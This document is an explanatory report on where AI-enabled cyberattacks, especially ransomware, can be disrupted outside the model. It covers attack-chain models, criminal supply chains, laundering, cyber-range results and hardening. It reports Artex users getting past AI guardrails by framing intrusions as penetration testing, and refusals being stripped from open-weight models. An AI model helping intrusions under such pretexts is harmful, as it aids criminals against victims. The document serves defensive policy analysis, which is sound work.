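# Where AI-enabled cyberattacks can be stopped outside the AI model

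## How a cyberattack is assembled, run and turned into money

In an AI-enabled cyberattack, the attackers use an AI system for part of the work, such as searching for flaws in software, writing malicious code or composing the e-mail that tricks an employee. AI companies try to make their models refuse such requests, but refusals have limits, partly because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose files its developer has published) and run it outside the developer's control. So police forces, security firms and governments also look for places to stop an attack outside the model. There are many candidates, because breaking into a computer is only one part of a profitable crime. The criminals also need servers to work from, a victim worth robbing, a way to collect payment and a way to turn it into money they can safely spend.

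An attack chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from reconnaissance (learning about possible targets) to spending the proceeds. Ransomware is the clearest example of the whole chain. It is malicious software, or malware, that encrypts a victim's files so that only the holder of a digital key can read them. The criminals then offer to sell the key. Most crews now also practise data extortion, which means they copy the files first and demand money for not publishing them.

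### Two models of a break-in

The best-known description of the chain comes from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the phrase "kill chain" from US military doctrine on targeting and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects a target.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker packs malware together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, in a form ready to send.
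3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example as an e-mail attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, through a flaw or because a user fell for a trick.
5. Installation: the attacker plants a back door in order to keep the access.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, and the attacker can now give it orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically copying data out.

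An attacker has to get through all seven stages, so a defender who blocks any one of them defeats the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts by the same intruders over seven months. In the first, the defenders block the delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit inside the package. In the second, the intruders get past those defences by changing their packaging and delivery route, but they reuse the exploit, which the defenders now know about. The argument depends on intruders having to reuse tools and servers to keep an intrusion economical. AI reduces the need to reuse tools. *The Changing Economics of Cybercrime-as-a-Service* (Singh, 2026), an analysis from the security firm WithSecure, describes malware that generates its code by querying an AI model as it runs, so defenders have no fixed program to recognise.

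Many security teams also use ATT&CK, a more detailed public catalogue of things real attackers have done, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts them into tactics, the attacker's reasons for a step ("trying to steal account names and passwords"), and techniques, the particular ways of doing it. MITRE's October 2026 update counts 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, including new ones that involve AI. Older texts list 14 tactics because MITRE split one in two in April 2026. The Resource Development tactic, in which the attacker gathers what the operation will need, has no full counterpart in the Lockheed model. The last tactic is Impact, in which the attacker manipulates, interrupts or destroys the victim's systems and data.

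### Before the break-in and after it

The intruders Hutchins and colleagues had in mind were spies. A spy has finished after copying the documents, and a state intelligence service does not have to launder its budget. A criminal who copies the same documents still has to make money from them.

*Mapping Threat Actor Behavior in the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Brammer, 2023), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, identifies every kind of business that attackers dealt with in four cases, three of them from the records of a firm that traces cryptocurrency. It adds a "resourcing" phase that the institute's earlier map of ransom payments lacked. One group had used a malware supplier, a service that disguises malware from antivirus programs, a private-network provider, a darknet market and a bulletproof host, which is a company that rents out servers and knowingly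 ignores abuse complaints and police requests. Another group had used an ordinary cloud provider instead of a bulletproof host. Four cases are too few to show how common either pattern is, but they do show that attackers start buying services well before the attack.

Criminologists already had a tool for this, the crime script, which sets out how offenders carry out one type of crime, from preparation to aftermath. *Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) uses a ten-step script to organise 453 Dutch police reports. The steps are developing malware and infrastructure, hiring ransomware from another group, gaining access, moving through the network, copying data out, encrypting files, communicating with the victim, taking payment, further blackmail, and cashing out. Cashing out means turning the proceeds, usually cryptocurrency, into money that the criminals can spend safely. *Your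 files have been encrypted* (Matthijsse, van 't Hoff-de Goede and Leukfeldt, 2023) presents a script based on 44 court documents and ten expert interviews, which also extends to the currency services that help with the laundering.

| Part of the attack | Lockheed Martin model | MITRE ATT&CK tactics | Ransomware crime script (Meurs and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing tools and renting servers | Weaponisation (the malware only) | Resource Development | Development; hiring ransomware |
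| Studying the target | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | No separate step |
| Getting in | Delivery, exploitation | Initial Access, Execution | Access |
| Staying in and spreading | Installation, command and control | Eight tactics, from Persistence to Command and Control | Lateral movement |
| Stealing or locking data | Actions on objectives | Collection, Exfiltration, Impact | Data exfiltration, encryption |
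| Bargaining and payment | None | No tactic of its own | Communication, payment, blackmail |
| Laundering and spending | None | None | Cash-out |

The extra rows matter because they cover stages where police and financial regulators do much of their work. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) matches five kinds of official action to the script. Freezing cryptocurrency disrupts payment, free decryption tools undo the encryption, and seizing a group's website interferes with the publication of stolen data. Arrests and sanctions target the people involved. Most of these actions have no obvious place in a model that ends when the data leaves the victim's network.

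### One ransomware attack from start to finish

The fullest official account of who does which job is *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Crime Agency. An ordinary attack on a manufacturer with a few hundred staff would go roughly like this.

A core group of developers writes the ransomware long before anyone targets the manufacturer. In ransomware-as-a-service, the arrangement the NCSC sees most often, partners called affiliates carry out the attacks with the group's tools for a share of the ransom. The group runs a web portal where affiliates generate their own copies of the malware. It often also provides a chat system for negotiating ransoms and a leak site, which names victims who have not paid and publishes their data. The affiliate in this story joins such a programme and rents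 servers, perhaps from a bulletproof host.

Meanwhile, one of the manufacturer's employees installs a pirated program on a home computer. The program contains an infostealer, malware that collects saved passwords and login sessions. The infostealer's operator sells what it collects on a criminal marketplace, where login details for most services cost less than $100. Nobody has targeted the manufacturer yet. The NCSC stresses that criminals gain most of their initial access opportunistically, then sift through a large number of victims for the ones worth ransoming. This is the reverse of the Lockheed model, in which the intruder starts by choosing a target.

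Initial access brokers, criminals who obtain access to networks and sell it, do this sifting. They buy stolen logins in bulk, test them to find those that open a company network, look up the company's size and value in business registers, and offer the access for some thousands of dollars. Singh reports that brokers increasingly sell active sessions that are already logged in. If a company responds by resetting passwords, the intruder may stay logged in.

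The affiliate buys the access. To move through the network, affiliates mostly use legitimate tools made for system administrators and security testers, so the authorities cannot simply ban them. The affiliate copies sensitive files to a rented server, launches the ransomware and leaves a note. Often the company learns of the attack only at this point, when four or five separate criminals may already have taken part.

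The affiliate then usually negotiates for the criminals, following something like a script. Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside LockBit* that the same stages recurred across 51 chats in a leaked database from the ransomware group LockBit. A specialist incident response firm may negotiate for the victim. Delay tends to favour the victim, and Meurs and colleagues note that, in the Dutch police's experience, attackers avoid long negotiations, which can lower the ransom. The manufacturer may also refuse to pay, especially if it has working backups, and according to the NCSC only a fairly small proportion of victims pay.

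If the manufacturer pays $500,000 in bitcoin, the affiliate typically gets $350,000 and the core group $150,000, based on the 70/30 split given in *Acting in Self-Defense* (Williams, 2025), an opinion piece in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. The NCSC put the core group's share at about 45% until shortly before 2023, and attributed the fall to competition between groups for affiliates. The broker sold the access for a fixed price and keeps that money whether or not the manufacturer pays. Some groups organise the work differently. Conti, a large group that broke apart in 2022, paid most of its operators a salary plus commission and kept most of the profit.

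A person or service then launders the money. Mixing services break the bitcoin into smaller transactions and pass them through several exchanges to obscure the trail, and eventually an exchange converts the money into ordinary currency. Some exchanges do this unknowingly, while others are complicit, as the US Treasury concluded when it sanctioned the exchange SUEX.

### What makes a stage a chokepoint

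As Hutchins and colleagues argue, breaking one link stops an attempt on one network. A criminal market recovers more easily, since an affiliate who loses a supplier can look for another. Breaking a link does lasting damage only if the link is a chokepoint, meaning a stage that attackers cannot skip, that few suppliers serve, that is slow or expensive to replace, and that defenders or authorities can reach. Much of this reasoning comes from a 2011 study of the spam trade.

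A chokepoint is different from a bottleneck in AI safety testing. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, call a stage a bottleneck when it takes an attacker significant time, effort or knowledge. Discovering an unknown software flaw was long a bottleneck in that sense, but it was never a chokepoint for ransomware because crews could use well-known flaws instead. The NCSC points out that many machines remain unpatched against such flaws.

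The first test is whether attackers can skip the stage, and some ransomware crews can skip even encryption, which seems essential to the crime. Singh finds that these crews threaten to publish stolen data instead, because this gives them the same leverage faster and with less risk of setting off alarms. A perfect defence against encryption would not stop those crews.

The LockBit leak suggests that ransomware affiliates may rely on very few suppliers to receive their money. Castaño and colleagues traced 19 bitcoin addresses linked to ransom payments and found that, after the group took its cut, the rest of the money went to two collecting addresses, which appear to belong to two different exchanges. If so, many affiliates were paid through only two companies. The sample is small and comes from a single group.

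The ransomware program itself is a poor place to stop an attack because criminals can replace it cheaply. They have offered the source code of Dharma, a well-known strain, for as little as $2,000, and leaks have made the code of other strains available to anyone. The NCSC concludes that a leak rarely hurts the original developers for long because they can easily start again under a new name.

Police can seldom arrest suspects who live in countries that will not cooperate, and many leading ransomware criminals do. Some exchanges are easier to reach than others. Brammer's maps mark each kind of business in the payment chain as regulated, or as unregulated or non-compliant, and the same bitcoin can be cashed out through either kind. A supervisor can order a regulated exchange to freeze an account, but governments have to rely on sanctions or seizures against the others.

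The answers to all four tests can change. Singh expects AI to let more capable crews do some of the work they used to buy, while weaker crews stay dependent on the market. A supplier that every crew needs this year could then end up serving mainly beginners.

People who fight ransomware disagree about which stage is the best place to intervene. The NCSC puts most weight on hardening targets, and argues that prompt patching, better passwords and a second proof of identity at login would interrupt most attacks. Singh sees more promise in cutting off suppliers that many crews share, since one operation then hurts all of them and makes criminals doubt the services they rely on. Brammer's work follows the Ransomware Task Force, which called in 2021 for attacking the profits. Conti's end gives that view some support, since the group disbanded for a time when its leader apparently left with most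 of the wage money. Others would break up the groups themselves through arrests, sanctions and exposure. Williams observes that many of LockBit's affiliates moved to newer brands when it went down. This is displacement, where crime shifts to another group, supplier, place or method instead of falling. These positions overlap (the NCSC and the National Crime Agency favour both hardening and action against shared services), and much of the disagreement is over the factual question of what criminals find hardest to replace.

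## What AI has made cheap in a cyberattack, and what it has not

By late 2026 AI had made the technical steps in the middle of a cyberattack much easier: scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing the code to exploit it and moving through the network. The evidence comes from controlled tests and real intrusions, and nearly all of it covers an attack only until the intruder obtains the data. Hacking skill helps little with the later work of negotiating a payment and laundering it.

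### What AI could do by late 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. Its older range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged fewer than two steps, though on a tenth of the computing budget later models got. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in six runs out of ten.

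AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI planted no route through it, so the models had to exploit unintended weaknesses. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Its computing cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

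AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help from GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company with people on watch might well notice an intruder within five hours. The test still shows that breaking into a fairly secure network does not take a skilled human if a model this good will help. The NCSC responded the same day with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

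Criminals already have less capable versions of the same thing. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets an AI model run hacking tools through many steps with little human direction. The one that worried officials most in autumn 2026 was Artex, and the main official account of it is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November. A developer published Artex in July for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The user describes a goal in ordinary language and Artex turns it into commands, relying on an outside AI model. On the attackers' installations that researchers examined, this was usually a cheap Chinese model from the DeepSeek Flash family, which showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing.

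In some Artex intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers used Artex to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The alert also said that an attack on customers of a backup service gave access to the systems of more than 2,250 other organisations. That claim is uncertain, because the version in the Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins.

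Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Artex's developer, who denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool, removed its code from GitHub in October. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition kept circulating, and by early November researchers could see more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. In a further warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI treated Artex as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks ("super intelligence" is its term for AI). Like the ransomware program, the hacking framework therefore fails the chokepoint test because anyone can replace it for almost nothing.

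The NCSC was more measured about what these tools add in its post of 24 November. It reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and named five frameworks besides Artex (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Yet none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and the AI agents ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now, although the NCSC expects that future frameworks may be stealthier.

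*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), published by Anthropic, gives the most detailed breakdown of which stages of an attack criminals use AI for. It uses MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques to classify the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% of the accounts had used the Claude model to develop capabilities, mostly malware. Only 6.5% had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Between the first and second halves of the year, however, use shifted from writing malware towards work inside networks that the attackers had already entered, and the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

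These are accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify, so they are not a random sample of criminals. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The period also ended before Artex was published, and the 6.5% figure is probably too low for late 2026.

### Why record patching came before the attacks

The same abilities help people who repair software. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, later credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the bugs it fixed in a single release. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Software makers then issued patches at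 record rates, but by late September officials had not observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month, but as of 3 November experts had yet to see a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

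A patch count measures how many flaws defenders have found and fixed, but not how many of those an attacker could have used. Pesoli and colleagues distinguish between a candidate report (a possible flaw that a model has flagged), a confirmed vulnerability, and an exploit chain, which combines flaws and techniques to reliably gain control of a target. Each has its own cost. They calculate the cost per confirmed vulnerability by adding the cost of generating candidates to the cost of checking them, then dividing by the number that prove genuine.

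As a hypothetical example, suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $1 each, an engineer spends two hours checking each one at $100 an hour, and 5% turn out to be real. Finding the 50 real flaws costs $201,000, or $4,020 each. If generating the candidates were free, each real flaw would still cost $4,000. The saving becomes large only when AI also does the checking.

A working chain of exploits against a well-defended product costs even more. In 2024 one broker was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million for an attack on iPhones that used flaws unknown to Apple. Most criminals have not needed one. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, in which attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of cases, stolen or misused credentials in 22% and phishing (deceptive messages) in 16%. Over the summer of 2026, AI models from four large developers reached real-world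 systems during security tests, and Martin notes that in most of those cases they also used basic means such as exposed credentials.

The timing of the autumn rise fits this account. The FBI dates malicious use of Artex from August and the NCSC dates the rise in attacks from September, so the increase followed the arrival of a convenient tool, which attackers used against old weaknesses. This is a correlation over a few months, and some attacks using newly found flaws may not have been discovered. Pesoli and colleagues were also writing in May, and it has become easier since then to turn a flaw into a working attack. On Zero Energy, the models assembled the whole attack themselves.

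### Google DeepMind's method for finding the expensive stages

If attackers already had easy ways in, a model's hacking score is a poor guide to how much more crime it will cause. Rodriguez and colleagues designed their 2025 evaluation method to address this problem. They argue that the main danger is AI making the slow, expensive or highly skilled stages of an attack much faster, cheaper or easier, so evaluators should identify those stages before testing any model.

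Rodriguez and colleagues began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, spread over more than 20 countries, along with Google's records of past intrusions. From these they chose seven types of attack that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a website or network with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
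- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page so that visitors' browsers run it

They then looked for the bottlenecks in each type and chose tests that measured how much a model reduced the time, skill or failure rate at those points. The published scores are only of historical interest, because they are for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

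To check their choice of bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google to each estimate what every stage of 13 famous attacks would cost if a Google specialist of middling skill repeated it without AI. The attacks included the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The researchers converted days of work into dollars at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponisation, which includes writing the exploit and the malware, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%. Delivery averaged 8% and exploitation 10%.

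On those averages, if AI made weaponisation free, 64% of the cost of an attack would remain. If it made reconnaissance free as well, 45% would remain, and the same budget would pay for a little over twice as many attacks.

The estimates are rough. All the experts worked for one company, only one or two of them priced each case, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. The cases also include Stuxnet, which is not the kind of attack ordinary ransomware crews build. Most importantly, the method uses the Lockheed Martin stages, so it assigns no cost to persuading a victim to pay or to laundering the ransom.

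### Costs, throughput and profit

Adding those later stages back takes only simple arithmetic. In this example, where every number is invented, a ransomware crew must do five kinds of work for each attack, and each kind has a cost and a monthly limit.

| Work (all figures invented) | Cost per attack | Most the crew can handle in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | $2,000 | 50 attacks |
| Getting in | $6,000 | 10 attacks |
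| Moving through the network and copying files | $6,000 | 8 attacks |
| Renting servers | $2,000 | 40 attacks |
| Negotiating and collecting payment | $4,000 | 12 attacks |
| Whole attack | $20,000 | 8 attacks |

The cost of an attack is the sum of its stages, so making one stage free saves only that stage's share. If AI gets the crew into any network for free, the cost falls from $20,000 to $14,000, a saving of 30%. The slowest stage limits how many attacks the crew can complete. The crew can still move through only eight networks a month, the same as before the change.

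If AI also did the work inside the network for free and without limit, the cost per attack would drop to $8,000 and the crew could carry out 12 attacks a month. Negotiation would then be the slowest stage, so better hacking would not increase the number of attacks. To carry out more, the crew would have to hire more negotiators or automate the negotiating.

Profit depends on the victims as well:

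profit = attacks × share of victims who pay × ransom after laundering costs − total cost of the attacks

Suppose a quarter of victims pay a $200,000 ransom and laundering costs 20% of it, leaving $160,000 per ransom. Before AI, eight attacks a month bring in $320,000 and cost $160,000, for a profit of $160,000. With AI doing the hacking, 12 attacks a month bring in $480,000 and cost $96,000, for a profit of $384,000.

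The same formula gives a rough idea of where intervention would hurt this crew. Seizing half its server capacity would do nothing, because the crew needs enough for 12 attacks and would still have enough for 20. Doubling the price of servers would cost it $24,000 a month. If laundering took 60% of each ransom instead of 20%, profit would fall to $144,000, and if only one victim in ten paid, to $96,000. Both are below what the crew made before it had AI.

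In one respect, AI strengthens the case for acting on payments, because money is now a larger part of what limits the crew. But cheaper attacks also make the crew harder to bankrupt. At $20,000 an attack, it needed 12.5% of victims to pay in order to break even, and at $8,000 it needs only 5%. At the old cost, a campaign that cut the payment rate to 10% would have put the crew out of business, with a loss of $32,000 a month. Now the crew would still make a profit, though a smaller one.

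Real crews can change the numbers by buying access instead of hacking, choosing richer victims or accepting smaller ransoms, and victims may become less willing to pay as attacks multiply. The arithmetic is useful for checking an argument, but it cannot forecast how much crime there will be.

### The trouble with multiplying success rates

The example assumed that every attack gets as far as the negotiation. A more realistic model would give each stage a chance of success, and the usual way to combine those chances is to multiply them. Anterola and colleagues did this in July 2026 for an attack on a company network. They took reconnaissance as certain to succeed and gave the remaining seven stages chances between 50% and 90%:

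0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.084

That calculation gives a predicted success rate of 0.084, or about one attack in 12. In AISI's end-to-end test on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten runs, a rate of 0.60. Anterola and colleagues present these as two estimates of the same quantity, describe the sevenfold gap as an open question, and leave the lower figure out of their estimates of harm.

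Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only ten runs, because a standard 95% interval for six successes in ten is about 0.26 to 0.88. Some of the gap arises because the stage rates are expert estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, whereas the cyber range tests the takeover of a company's network. The test also starts after the intruder has a foothold and does not include extortion. Leaving out the rates for initial access and the final stage gives a product of about 0.17, still less than a third of the test result.

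Multiplying the numbers works if each one is the chance of passing a stage for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. Experts rarely have that number and tend to give an average for attackers in general. That average can be too low for later stages, because skilled attackers are good at most stages and so are more likely to get that far. If, to use invented figures again, half of all attackers pass any stage 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is 50%, and three stages appear to give a success rate of 12.5%. The true rate is 36.5%, nearly all of it from the skilled half.

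An AI agent that fails at a step can also try again, using only more computing. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that raising the computing budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and without requiring more skill from the operator. But the test range has no defenders to respond to repeated attempts, so 0.60 is probably too high for a well-watched company. Halving the success rate at one stage will not reliably halve the number of successful attacks, because attackers may retry or find another route.

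### Whether defences belong inside the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the best-known argument that making models refuse to help attackers cannot be the main defence. In its phishing example, a message that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment is an ordinary business e-mail. The harm lies in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write all phishing e-mails only by refusing to write any e-mails. Defences should therefore concentrate on the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, that means e-mail scanners and lists of malicious links.

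They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They also accept that a company running a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's own service, has an advantage. It can review hundreds of requests from one account, which makes misuse much easier to recognise than it is from a single request.

Critics reply that the essay's title goes too far, because the best place for a safeguard varies with the misuse. Anthropic's experience partly supports them. The company found and banned the 832 accounts, and it now blocks requests for ransomware development or mass data theft in real time on its most capable models. A verification programme lets legitimate security workers continue. Agentic attacks also weaken the argument about missing context. A request for one e-mail reveals little, but the provider can see most of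 the attack when someone has a model scan a network, break in, collect passwords and copy out files.

The provider still cannot see whether the network's owner agreed to the activity. A penetration tester and a criminal may issue the same commands, and the Artex users who described their work as testing were exploiting that ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor's point still holds here, which explains why identity checks on customers have become part of the defence.

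None of this helps once a capable model's files are public. Users of an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, and no provider monitors their accounts. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor cited an analysis finding that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. But the NCSC now attributes the low cost of the new attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing a model openly doubles the harm it enables compared with public access through a company's service, and that filters on such a service remove only about half of the harm, though they acknowledge that these figures are guesses.

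Safeguards in closed models can still delay attackers. AISI compared open and closed models on hacking tasks in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the latest jumps in closed models so quickly. If they did, a model that anyone could download and run without safeguards could beat Zero Energy by about the middle of 2027.

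## The case for hardening targets

Whichever AI model attackers use, they still need a way into a network, and the network's owner has some control over how many ways in there are. Hardening means closing as many as possible and limiting what an intruder can do once inside. The NCSC is the most prominent supporter of putting hardening first. Its best evidence comes from the attacks of autumn 2026, which three of its officials describe in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, and Martin reports that the officials believed good security practice could prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

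The NCSC's American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), agrees. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), to which the Canadian cyber agency contributed, states that the frameworks let attackers go after more organisations and try more routes into each, but change neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they target. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany.

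The NCSC's claim covers only the attacks it knows about. Defenders most easily notice noisy attacks that use familiar methods, so the claim may leave out quieter ones. The main difficulty with this position is that the victims had not followed the good practice that would have protected them.

### What each defence stops

Suppose an attacker points an agentic framework at the manufacturer from the earlier ransomware example. The framework first looks for anything reachable from the internet, such as the website, a remote login page, or perhaps a forgotten test server. If the company has switched off the test server, the framework has one less thing to attack, and the company has one less machine to patch in an emergency. CISA puts reducing exposure at the top of its list. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) describes a stricter version from Florian Roth, head of research at the security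 firm Nextron Systems. His "defensive minimalism" means cutting what attackers can reach down to the few functions that staff need for their work.

For services that have to stay online, the company depends on patching to block the exploitation stage. Once it installs the fix, an exploit for that flaw no longer works.

An attacker may try to log in as an employee. An ordinary one-time code offers limited protection, because the employee can be tricked into typing it into a fake login page. Phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only with the genuine site, so the fake page collects nothing useful. This blocks initial access through deceptive messages and most stolen passwords, but criminals have found other ways around login checks. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review from Google's incident response firm Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026), describes groups that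 phone a company's IT help desk and talk their way past the staff. Others steal the tokens that keep a user logged in.

If the attacker gets in, separation inside the network limits how far the intrusion spreads. The manufacturer can put its office computers, factory machines and customer records on separate segments, and give each account only the permissions its user needs. An intruder who takes over the web server should then be able to reach very little else. CISA advises both measures for devices that face the internet.

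Detection can interrupt any later stage before the data leaves, and the frameworks are easier to detect because they are noisy. CISA tells defenders to watch for bursts of activity, security tools that suddenly stop working, and machines that start contacting unfamiliar outside services. It also advises sending logs to a separate, protected system where an intruder cannot tamper with them. Kutscher found that victims discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. But the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14.

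At the last stage of an attack, after the attacker has encrypted the files, backups let the company restore them without buying a key. Kutscher reports that ransomware crews now attack the backups too, for instance by deleting them from cloud storage. Mandiant recommends keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. The company also has to practise restoring from them, since an untested backup may turn out to be incomplete. Backups don't help against data extortion, in which the attacker threatens to publish copied files, so other defences have to stop the copying.

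### The race between patch and exploit

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what the flaw was. Installing the fix protects owners from that flaw, but until they do, they are in more danger than before the fix came out.

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly survey of breaches, the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). Its announcement of the latest edition, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), reports that attackers now need hours rather than months to exploit a known flaw, partly because of AI. Meanwhile, defenders' median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited, down from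 38% a year earlier.

Verizon blames the volume of flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations had nearly 50% more flaws from CISA's list to patch in 2025. Tenable sells tools for managing such flaws, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but it also supplied some of Verizon's data.

The table below shows why more fixes can leave a slow organisation less safe. It adds up the days that each of the year's flaws leaves an organisation exposed, from the day an exploit appears until the day the organisation patches. The number of relevant flaws and the exploit times are invented, and the slow organisation takes Verizon's median of 43 days to patch.

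| Situation (flaws and exploit times invented) | Relevant flaws a year | Days from fix to exploit | Exposure if patching takes 43 days | Exposure if patching takes 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow exploits | 4 | 30 | 52 days | None |
| Fast exploits | 4 | 1 | 168 days | 8 days |
| Fast exploits and more flaws | 6 | 1 | 252 days | 12 days |

The extra flaws add 84 days of exposure for the slow organisation and only four for the fast one. Both have the same fixes available, and the only difference is how long they take to install them.

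Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 exploitation began an average of seven days before a patch was released. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months could make this average much longer, and it excludes flaws that were never exploited, which are the majority. Still, an owner who relies on patching alone has no protection until a patch is released, and needs reduced exposure, separation and detection to cover that period.

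These figures provide little evidence about the autumn's attacks. Verizon's data runs from November 2024 to October 2025, before the current hacking frameworks spread, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches. Conventional exploitation was already common. Verizon traced 31% of breaches to exploited flaws, up from 20% in the previous edition according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, making them the most common way in for the first time. Mandiant's figure is 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11%, access left over from an earlier compromise at 10% and, as SecurityWeek reports, stolen credentials at 9%. E-mail phishing accounted for only 6%. In ransomware cases, an earlier compromise was the most common route, at 30%.

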